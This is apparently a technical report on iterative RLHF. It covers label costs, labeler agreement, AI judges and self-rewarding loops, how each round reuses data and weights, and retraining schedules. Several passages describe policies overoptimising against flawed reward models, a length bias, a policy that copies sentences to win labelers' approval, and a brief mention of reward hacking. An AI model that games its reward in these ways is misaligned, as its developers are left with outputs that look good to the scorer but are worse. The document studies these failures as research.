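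Anthropic gave less guidance and mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. It chose workers by the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. More labels of this kind would not have corrected the error, because the workers did not notice it.

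According to Lambert's textbook, one human preference label costs between $1 and more than $10. A $500,000 contract would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons before any are discarded. A label from an AI judge costs less than one cent, so the same money would buy at least 50 million. Even buyers who can afford human labels may not get them, because good vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets.

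### How often do people agree?

Agreement rates give a rough idea of how reliable the labels are:

| Developer and year | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers | About 63% |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Labelers who had no part in the training data | 77.3% |
| Apple, 2025 | Human graders | About 70% to 80% |

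Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because the prompts, responses and people all differed. Apple's figure is also the share of examples without disagreement, so it depends on how many graders saw each example.

OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate between labelers implies that each labeler picks the more popular response about 84% of the time, assuming that all pairs are equally difficult. If each labeler picks it with probability q, two labelers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.726 when q ≈ 0.84. Even a reward model that always picked the more popular response would then match only about 84% of individual labels. The agreement rate also doesn't measure mistakes that labelers share, such as a preference for answers with impressive but broken links.

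OpenAI used the second group of labelers to test whether the trained model's behaviour also suited people who had not shaped it. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They agreed with one another slightly more than the original labelers did, so screening did not visibly improve consistency, though OpenAI had designed it to find people who were sensitive to other groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful responses.

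### A fixed reward model as the judge

According to the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook, the two main difficulties with preference data are that it is costly and complex to collect and that it needs to be collected on the current model's own responses. An AI judge eases both because it can label a new model's responses within hours.

*RLHF Workflow* is a detailed public recipe for this approach. As mentioned earlier, its judge was a frozen reward model trained on open comparison datasets. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model to get an SFT policy. They divided 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and each round had four steps:

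1. The current policy generated several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. The reward model scored them.
3. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a preference pair. The researchers dropped a pair if the two were identical.
4. They trained the next policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

Pairing the best response with the worst lets the new policy learn from large differences instead of near-ties. The researchers present this as a form of exploration because it gives a wider range of responses than two random samples would.

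The table shows scores on three automated tests in which a language model judges the answers. A dash means the researchers report no score.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| One-shot DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | – | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a different reward model | 20.7 | – | 24.3 |

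The iterative policy beat one-shot DPO on all three. Its scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests were close to or higher than the SFT policy's. On AlpacaEval 2, it also beat Meta's chat version of the same model, which scored 22.9.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the reward model. When the researchers replaced theirs with UltraRM-13B, an older open model, the policy scored slightly below one-shot DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds of training. UltraRM-13B had a stronger bias towards long answers. Its scores correlated with response length at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for the researchers' own reward model, and the resulting policy's answers were 14% longer. The two reward models also differed in size and training data, so length bias may not fully explain the result.

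Penalising length in the reward shortened the answers by 42%. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, which adjusts for length, and lowered the Arena-Hard score, which did not. The researchers could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score as high as 44.8, but only with a significant drop on the academic tests. They chose which version to present by having people look at answers to randomly chosen prompts.

Because the reward model is frozen, later rounds cannot correct a bias towards length unless someone notices it and intervenes, as the researchers did with their penalty.

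### Can a policy judge itself?

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model. The policy generated several responses, then scored them under a different prompt that had it act as a judge. The scores determined the preference pairs for the next round of DPO. The researchers did this because human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the policy.

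After three rounds, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model outscored several commercial models of 2023 on AlpacaEval 2, including Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4. It also improved as a judge of responses. However, AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show that people would have agreed with the ranking.

What information can such a loop add? *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy, with the current policy as the reference, gives

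$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_t(y\mid x)\Big)\;=\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. With β = 1, each round squares the odds between two responses, so a policy that starts at 60% for one answer and 40% for the other gives the first answer 69% after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. Nothing in the loop depends on which answer is true, so the first answer becomes more likely even if it is wrong.

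In this simplified version, self-rewarding can only reinforce what the policy already tends to do. Yuan and colleagues' version may do better, because a model judging a response can sometimes recognise a mistake it makes when writing. The advantage disappears on problems where the model is no better at checking answers than at producing them. Mathematics may be one such area. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly there, and tries to improve them by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

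### Retraining the reward model without people

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, kept a separate reward model but updated it without new human labels. After running ordinary RLHF with PPO, they sampled ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy. They retrained the reward model using these responses and the original comparisons, then trained a new policy starting from the SFT model.

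One version of their method creates artificial comparisons. It groups the ten responses by meaning, putting two responses together if each implies the other. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. For example, if seven of ten answers say that a treaty dates from 1848, the reward model learns to prefer that date. If no group is big enough, the method creates no comparison for that prompt.

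The other version creates no labels. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same prompt share and to discard superficial differences, which familiarises the model with the new policy's style. This is an odd objective for a model that has to tell such responses apart, although the original human comparisons still train it to do so.

Both versions used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 10,000 comparisons. The table shows win rates on 805 prompts against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each policy was evaluated by the same kind of judge that labeled its training data, so humans provided both the training comparisons and the evaluations for the last column.

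| Method | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Retraining on shared features | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| Retraining on artificial comparisons | 50.2% | 57.4% |

The gains are small, and the 2.3-point gain with human judges could easily be due to chance, because a win rate measured on 805 prompts has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. The PPO figures also came from an earlier study. Gains in the same direction with both judges and on two smaller test sets make a real improvement more likely. However, the experiment included no version with fresh human labels, so it does not measure how much of the benefit of fresh labels the method recovers.

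The artificial comparisons add one assumption, that the most common answer is the best. This is reasonable for factual questions with one right answer. It is little help for poems, where good responses can differ in meaning, and it reinforces any mistake the policy makes most of the time.

### Where do people still do the comparing?

Automatic checks can add information that neither the reward model nor the policy has. If the known answer to a calculation is 41, a check rejects 42 even when every model prefers it. Lambert describes a similar method for instruction following. For example, the developer prompts a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, then prompts it again without that condition. The first response becomes the preferred one, and a short program confirms that it is all lowercase. He reports that such pairs can work better than judgements of overall quality for narrow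 tasks like these.

For coding, Apple in 2024 had its model write both the solutions and the tests, then kept the solution that passed the most tests. This check would miss an error if the solution and its tests shared the same misunderstanding, so Apple also filtered the collected examples by the number of tests passed, which left about 12,000.

In Apple's 2025 report, the reward for mathematics problems and for science problems with images came from rule-based checks of the final answer. For general requests, which covered text, images, and many languages, the reward came from a model that Apple had trained on a large volume of preference data. The report's analysis of disagreements concerns human graders. Apple credits RLHF with significant gains, especially in human preference. Across languages, people preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model by 16 to 9.

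For tasks that involve software tools, Apple asked annotators for corrections instead of comparisons. They gave the model a request and watched it call one tool after another. When it made a mistake, they could go back to any earlier point, fix the error and let the model continue. This produced a complete correct example with the failed attempts branching off it. Comparing two long attempts would not have shown where the worse one went wrong.

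Open models depend more on AI judges. Lambert's textbook discusses Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families from the research institute Ai2 that used AI-generated preference data. NVIDIA's open Nemotron models are an exception, since they draw on HelpSteer, a series of published datasets of human judgements. Lambert also describes the growing use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria an AI judge uses to score a response. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to tasks with no single correct answer, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

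Businesses also pay for human comparisons to test finished models. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous models, reached annual revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of starting to sell such tests. OpenAI has collected comparisons from the people who wrote the prompts by showing ChatGPT users two responses side by side.

In the 2026 announcement of its third generation of models, Apple reports that in-house graders preferred the new server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the previous year's on 8.7%. The company does not use its customers' interactions for training. It mentions "multi-stage reinforcement learning" but does not specify where the rewards came from. People still judge Apple's finished versions, but it is unclear from the announcement how much they still contribute to training them.

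## What should each round keep from the rounds before it?

A new round can reuse the comparisons, the reward models and the policy weights from earlier rounds. It seems safest to train the reward model on all the comparisons so far, use only the newest reward model, and restart the policy from the SFT model. The main evidence is a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, who tested each choice on small models. Large developers mostly make the same choices, although some carry the policy's weights forward.

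### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues took their instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for testing RLHF methods with simulated judges. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, first fine-tuned on example responses. In each round, it generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model of 70 million or 160 million parameters and optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. They measured the results with gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

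The KL penalty was too weak to restrain the policy. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. First-round policies overoptimised severely, and their average gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at those distances.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, probably because the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's, leaving fewer large errors for each new batch to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whichever options the researchers chose. Average scores hid part of it, but the full distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough.

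More rounds are also not guaranteed to remove the rest. Wolf and colleagues draw on performative prediction, a theory about models that change what they predict. In that theory, repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a small difference in reward can produce a very different policy.

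### Which comparisons should train the reward model?

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on only the latest batch had 1,000 comparisons, and one trained on all four batches had 4,000. The third option, a fixed-size sample, also had 1,000, with 250 from each batch. In this test, the policy always restarted from the SFT model, and only the newest reward model scored the policy's responses.

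Pooling worked best, followed by the sample, which did slightly better than the latest batch alone. This ranking was already visible in the second round, and pooling's lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Because a sample could repeat instructions, the researchers also tried using each instruction exactly once, which made little difference.

Much of pooling's lead may come from having four times as many comparisons. The sample and the latest batch were the same size, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether old comparisons are useful. Replacing three-quarters of the new comparisons with older ones helped slightly. The batches were also tiny. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. If a similar threshold applied here, only the pooled data ever exceeded it. A developer who collects 100,000 comparisons in every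 batch would probably gain less from pooling.

Human labels give more direct evidence about the effect of the data's age. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, then tested it on individual batches from late 2024. The table shows how often the reward model predicted annotators' choices between responses in recorded conversations.

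| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that was right on 72.5% of September's comparisons was right on only 57.2% of October's. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy on future batches was between 50% and 55%, close to chance. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by at least 12 percentage points in the table and barely changed accuracy on the older ones.

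Users, prompts and product features changed along with the policy, so any of them could have contributed to the drop from one batch to the next. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they held these test comparisons out of training. If the comparisons were in the training data, some of the jump on each new batch is memorisation. They trained no reward model on the latest batch alone, so the table shows that pooling batches does little harm, but not that it works better than replacing the old data.

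Old comparisons can stay useful because they rarely become false. If people preferred response A to response B in September, they probably still do in December, even if the model no longer writes either. Standard theory relies on this stability. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the loop that adds one comparison at a time and refits the reward model to the whole collection. This reasoning fails if the standard of judgement changes. Nie and colleagues attribute their success with pooling comparisons across rounds to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant. A developer who rewrites the guidelines after a pilot batch has a good reason to discard that batch.

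Comparisons from early rounds matter more when each round restarts the policy from the SFT model than when it continues from the last round's policy. A restarted policy again produces the kinds of responses that people compared in the first round, and the reward model has to score them correctly before the policy can improve beyond them.

Training only on the latest policy's responses may carry a further risk. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop that trains the reward model only on the current policy's responses. Ordinary policy training doesn't account for how those responses will shape the next reward model. They argue that the policy can therefore settle on bad responses that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those responses can reinforce the mistake. In their small experiments, this was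 most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Their analysis doesn't include a store of older comparisons, so it doesn't show whether pooling them with new ones would prevent the problem.

### Should the policy train on old data too?

Preference data that is still useful for training a reward model can be too old for training the policy. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each, Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference data, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. For both, it dropped near-ties and used only pairs in which the annotator had marked one response as better or significantly better.

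The split makes sense because the two models use comparisons differently. A reward model has to score whatever the policy generates, so it benefits from variety. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular responses in each pair, and Tang and colleagues found that a pair helps most when the policy is likely to generate such responses at that point in training. Meta gave a similar reason, that the latest pairs came from the best models of the previous rounds and so were closer to what the new policy would generate. *RLHF Workflow* trained DPO on every pair so far and still improved over three rounds, so old pairs are not necessarily harmful.

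Prompts also become less useful as they age. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies from the same checkpoint, varying only the age of the prompts. One policy used prompts from conversations with the latest version, and the other used prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the policy with recent prompts did 10.6% better on engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, and 1.6% better on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used them. These are gains in engagement, which is not the same as quality.

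### Is it worth keeping old reward models?

A developer can combine the reward models already trained on the comparisons instead of pooling the comparisons themselves. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights to make a single new model. Score averaging requires running every old reward model on every response. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaging for reward models partly because only the merged model has to be run.

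Averaging the scores or weights of 70-million-parameter reward models worked about as well as using the newest model alone, and worse than pooling the comparisons. Coste and colleagues also found little benefit from averaging scores in a single round, but their ensemble members were all trained on the same comparisons, whereas the reward models here were trained on responses from different policies.

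That difference can weaken an average, because old reward models are least reliable on the newest responses, but a simple average weights all the models equally. In the earlier example with three responses, a flawed reward model gave the best response 0.54 and the worst 0.64. Suppose three old reward models still give those scores, while the newest gives the true values of 0.9 and 0.4. The newest model alone puts the best response ahead by 0.5. Averaging all four models cuts that lead to 0.05, and taking each response's lowest score cuts it to 0.14.

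Another weakness of taking the lowest score is that raw scores from separately trained reward models are not comparable. Unless the developer first puts them on a common scale, a model whose scores all happen to be lower will always supply the lowest score, and the other models will have no effect.

Pooling had a clear lead with reward models of 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, using the average score or the lowest score came close to matching it by the fourth round. Larger models probably make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses, so including an old model's score would do less harm. Commercial reward models are hundreds of times larger still, so pooling's lead may not carry over to them.

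Meta also averaged models for Llama 3, but for a different purpose. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, it averaged models trained with different data or settings. This smooths out the quirks of individual training runs but does not by itself restore anything from an earlier round.

### Where should the new policy start?

The three options for the policy's starting weights are settings of one dial. If θ_k stands for the weights at the end of round k, the next round starts from

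$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} + \eta\,\theta_k$$

With η = 1, the policy continues from where the last round ended. With η = 0, it restarts from the SFT model. Values in between give an interpolated policy. If Δ_k is the change that training made in round k, the formula becomes

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1} = \theta^{\text{SFT}} + \eta\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_k)$$

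With interpolation at η = 0.3, the next round starts with 30% of every earlier change, so a bad change from the first round shrinks but remains unless later training undoes it.

Restarting was the most robust option in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The fair comparison is with restarted policies whose reward models were also trained on fixed-size samples of the data, and these improved every round. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarted ones, and the worst-affected seeds never recovered.

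In theory, further training can completely reverse the damage from overoptimisation, so it is not obvious why a continued policy should fail. The next reward model has been trained on that policy's bad responses. In the three-response example, the overoptimised policy wrote the worst response 86% of the time. If the next reward model scored all three responses correctly, the ideal policy at a KL coefficient of 0.1 would write the best response about 96% of the time when continuing from the overoptimised policy, compared with 95% when starting from the SFT model.

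PPO falls short of this ideal because it learns only from responses that the policy generates. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, which long training tends to cause. If a policy generates nearly the same bad response every time, it almost never produces a better one for PPO to reinforce. The next batch of preference data is also less informative, because the judge has to compare nearly identical responses. A restarted policy can still learn from the labels on the bad responses, but it doesn't start out prone to generating them.

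The KL penalty also gives less protection to a policy that continues from the previous round. When Wolf and colleagues interpolated, they measured divergence from the start of the current round, so the penalty left out the distance the policy had moved in earlier rounds. A restarted policy has to move that distance again, but the penalty always counts its total distance from the SFT model.

Restarting discards the policy's training from earlier rounds. Four rounds took 24,000 PPO steps, but the final policy's weights reflected only the last 6,000. The earlier steps were useful only for producing responses to label. A restarted policy can also improve only as much as one round of training allows, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that interpolation might overtake restarting over more rounds. Interpolation did better with the larger reward model, probably because the policy overoptimised less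 against it and so gave the next round a better starting point.

The simulation may exaggerate the danger of continuing. Each run trained for all 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, while a developer would normally stop earlier and discard a policy that had clearly got worse. The simulation also used the same gold model to label the data and measure the results, whereas human judges disagree, make mistakes and change their standards. The ranking of the options is most convincing when an early round has gone wrong, and less so when every round ends with a good checkpoint.

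### Carrying part of the weights forward

Interpolation did better in a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained a Gemma model of about 7 billion parameters over five iterations and averaged weights at three points in each.

During training, the KL penalty compared the policy with a moving average of its own recent weights instead of with the fixed SFT model. Each step moved this average 1% of the way towards the current policy, so half of any gap would close in about 69 steps if the policy stopped changing. The penalty slowed sudden changes but allowed larger changes over time. With the same coefficient and a fixed SFT reference, the reward soon stopped rising.

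At the end of an iteration, Ramé and colleagues merged two policies that had trained on the same prompts in different orders. The changes in their weights were nearly perpendicular. Averaging two perpendicular changes of equal length gives a change only 71% as long, which pulls the merged model back towards its starting point. They instead used spherical interpolation, which keeps the original length and produced higher rewards than plain averaging, with slightly more divergence.

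Finally, they moved the merged policy back towards the policy that started the iteration, usually keeping 30% of the change. Because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, this can keep about 30% of the extra reward with only 9% of the divergence. In the experiments, moving back did reduce divergence proportionally more than reward.

The results improved for three iterations and then levelled off. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, the policies scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 in successive iterations, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better". The third policy also beat Google's release of the same model on a range of tests, scoring 66.8 against 55.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

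This is good evidence that a policy can build on earlier weights without collapsing. It is weaker evidence about loops with human feedback, because the reward model stayed fixed and nobody supplied new labels between iterations. The first three iterations also took 46,000 training steps across both policies, compared with 9,000 for one ordinary run, so extra training may explain some of the gain.

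Earlier policies can also influence the next round through the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses a blend of the current and earlier policies, with learned weights, as the reference for the next round of DPO. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of earlier checkpoints as the reference for reinforcement learning. In both cases, the penalty no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its original starting point, so a developer who relies on that distance has to track it separately.

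### What do large developers carry forward?

Several large systems pool their comparisons and restart their policies, as the simulation would recommend:

| System | Reward-model data | Policy weights at the start of a round |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | All comparisons so far | The original starting model |
| Llama 2, 2023 | All comparisons so far, plus open datasets | The pretrained base model |
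| Llama 3, 2024 | All comparisons so far, without near-ties | The pretrained base model |
| Command A, 2025 | A large mixed set, then a smaller set of better data | The latest merged or trained model |
| Meta's AI characters, 2026 | All comparisons so far | Llama 3.1 70B |

In Meta's systems, a restarted policy still benefits from earlier rounds because it trains on responses from better models. For Llama 3, the best checkpoint from the previous round usually generated the responses for rejection sampling fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues rebuilt their rejection sampling dataset for every version, using the latest conversations. For some prompts, the responses came from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in parallel but did not deploy.

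*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that works with images and video, describes the same idea as an explicit rule. After reinforcement learning, the new policy answers the fine-tuning prompts again, and each new answer replaces the old one if the reward model scores it higher. The developers then train a fresh starting model on the improved data and begin the next round of reinforcement learning from that model.

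Restarting the weights therefore removes less drift than it seems to. If a policy has a flaw that the reward model doesn't penalise, the selected responses will contain it and the next model will learn it. Early rounds of Llama 3 produced data with too many emojis and exclamation marks, so Meta wrote rules to filter or edit that data. It also limited the share of examples with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry". Training the 405-billion-parameter model on code it had generated did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began running the programs to check them. Selection can also lose good behaviour, as happened with Llama 2's ability to write rhymes.

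Cohere instead carried its weights forward. *Command A* (2025) describes how the company trained six specialist models from a common starting point, merged them, trained six more from the merged model with preference data or checkable rewards, and merged again. Cohere then alternated between training the resulting model on fixed preference pairs and reinforcement learning on new responses, until human preference for the model stopped improving. The reward model that chose the pairs and scored the responses was trained partly on human judgements, so Cohere could repeat this stage without a new batch of human labels each time.

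To limit drift during reinforcement learning, Cohere penalised changes to the weights and kept training on a set of high-quality examples. It reports that alternating between the two kinds of training also helped to prevent regressions and reward hacking. When a specialist lost an older skill, most often the ability to handle long documents, merging it with the model it came from restored much of that skill and kept the new one. Cohere found that spherical interpolation had no significant advantage over plain averaging for combining its specialists.

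## How often should the models be retrained?

In simulations, retraining more often improves the model more per label. When people provide the labels, large developers have typically retrained every week or every few weeks, because people need time to label carefully and developers need time to check the results. No published experiment seems to compare several retraining intervals using human labels, so the best interval for a real project is unknown.

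### Why OpenAI switched to batches

OpenAI's first RLHF experiments on language models came close to continuous updating. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in the other two it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four responses.

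In the continuous runs, people labelled the current policy's responses throughout training. A formula set the number of labels the system needed before it could generate the nth of its N = 2 million training responses:

$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{n}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

The researchers collected some labels before policy training and the rest during it. They needed 75% of the remaining labels by the halfway point of training, so labelling was fastest early on. Training paused whenever labelling fell behind schedule. The researchers trained the reward model 20 times in all, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

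They also trained one-shot versions with the same number of labels. Labelers then compared the results:

| Task | Labels | Preferred continuous | Preferred one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive stories | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh responses made no clear difference on the simple style tasks but helped with summaries. For Reddit, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 71%, but its results give 64%. Both figures are uncertain because training runs varied a lot. For example, a continuous policy trained on 60,000 Reddit labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

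Ziegler and colleagues concluded that continuous collection was necessary for the best summaries, but they planned to stop using it. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch temporarily to one-shot training to find the bug.

Label quality suffered too. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labelling company Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return each label. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's labels. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

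This had a large effect on the summaries. Labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and many seem to have favoured copied sentences because they were quick to check. The final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The one-shot labels came through the same fast system, so the experiment does not show how well one-shot training would have done with more carefully checked labels.

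Ziegler and colleagues proposed batches as a compromise that would allow days for labels to arrive and let a developer test or rerun each step separately. They also cited a 2016 study of dialogue systems that found batched and continuous training performed similarly in simulation.

A break between batches also gives people a chance to notice mistakes. During one of OpenAI's runs, a bug reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate very low. The researchers were asleep until training had finished. With batches, someone could have seen the result before paying for labels on it, although the bug would still have occurred.

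OpenAI adopted batches in its next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). It sent large batches of comparisons to labelers and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. It also gave labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In the earlier project, labelers and researchers had picked the same Reddit summary out of four less than half the time, while the researchers had agreed with one another 61% of the time. Batching made closer supervision easier, but it was only one of several changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to batching alone.

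Most batches also included a test for changes in the labelers' standards. Labelers compared summaries from the same supervised model with human-written ones, so any change in how often they preferred one to the other would have come from a change in their standards. That rate stayed roughly constant.

Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for when to retrain or which policies to sample from. Their four successive reward-model datasets grew unevenly:

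| Dataset | New labels | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 |

Fewer than a quarter of the final labels were for comparisons that included a summary from a PPO-trained policy. Many of the others compared summaries from supervised models with each other or with human-written ones.

### What do extra rounds cost?

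Retraining on all the data means processing old labels again in every round. With K equal batches of n labels, the first reward model trains on n labels, the second on 2n, and the last on Kn. The total is

$$n(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = Kn\cdot\frac{K+1}{2}$$

One-shot training processes Kn labels once, so the loop processes (K + 1)/2 times as many examples. With eight rounds of 25,000 labels, the loop processes 900,000 examples, compared with 200,000 for one-shot training. If we count one reward model per dataset, Stiennon and colleagues' four datasets total about 165,000 examples, or 2.5 times the 64,709 in the final dataset.

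Policy training also takes compute, usually more than reward model training, because the model has to generate responses as it learns. If each round restarts the policy and trains it for the same number of steps, eight rounds take eight times as many steps as one.

Time can matter more than computing. Suppose labelers produce 25,000 comparisons a week, and every new version takes another week to train and evaluate. For a project with 200,000 labels:

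| Rounds | Reward-model examples processed | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 12 |
| 8 | 900,000 | 16 |
| 20 | 2,100,000 | 28 |

The developer can save most of the extra weeks by having people label the old version's responses while the new one trains. But then the labels are always one version behind, so the developer loses part of the benefit of retraining.

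Frequent retraining also makes new versions harder to evaluate, because each one differs less from the last. If a new version wins 58% of comparisons with its predecessor, about 150 comparisons give a margin of error of 8 percentage points, just small enough to rule out a tie. A version that wins 52% needs about 2,400. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it.

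Under Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the gold score. Going from four rounds to eight would add only as much as going from one to two, but it would take 400,000 extra examples instead of 100,000. Even this formula, which is optimistic as explained earlier, gives little reason to run dozens of expensive rounds.

Developers can reduce the amount of training by making later batches larger. If the total number of labels doubles each round, from 12,500 to 200,000 over five rounds, the reward models process 387,500 examples, compared with 600,000 for five equal batches. With doubling, the total stays below twice the number processed by training once on all the labels, however many rounds there are. But half of all the labels then come from the last batch, so there is less chance to correct any errors the final policy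 introduces.

The other way to reduce training compute is to stop retraining from scratch. A system that makes small updates as labels arrive can process each label about once, no matter how often it updates.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of four schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared one-shot, batched and continuous RLHF with up to 200,000 labels. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone SFT. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human raters. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a Bradley-Terry probability, and sampled a choice, so it sometimes chose the response with the lower score.

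The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. The researchers used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. They measured a policy's win rate as the average probability that the simulated judge would prefer its response to the SFT model's.

The four methods differed in these ways:

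| Method | Responses shown to the judge | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Two from the SFT model | Once, after all the labels |
| Batched | Two from the latest version | Every 25,600 labels |
| Continuous | Two random ones from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Continuous with selected pairs | The pair about which the reward model is least certain | Every 64 labels |

The batched method retrained both models after every 400 batches of 64 prompts. Each time, it restarted them from their original weights and trained them on all the data so far. This is the schedule used in the estimate above. The continuous methods kept updating the same two models.

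Models trained with earlier continuous methods improved for a while, and then their win rates fell sharply. A developer could go back to a checkpoint from before the drop, or delay the drop with a lower learning rate, but both led to worse results than the new method.

The new method prevents the collapse with a small change to the policy update. For a pair of responses, let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that the first beats the second. The update multiplies its push on the first response's probability by

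$$p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

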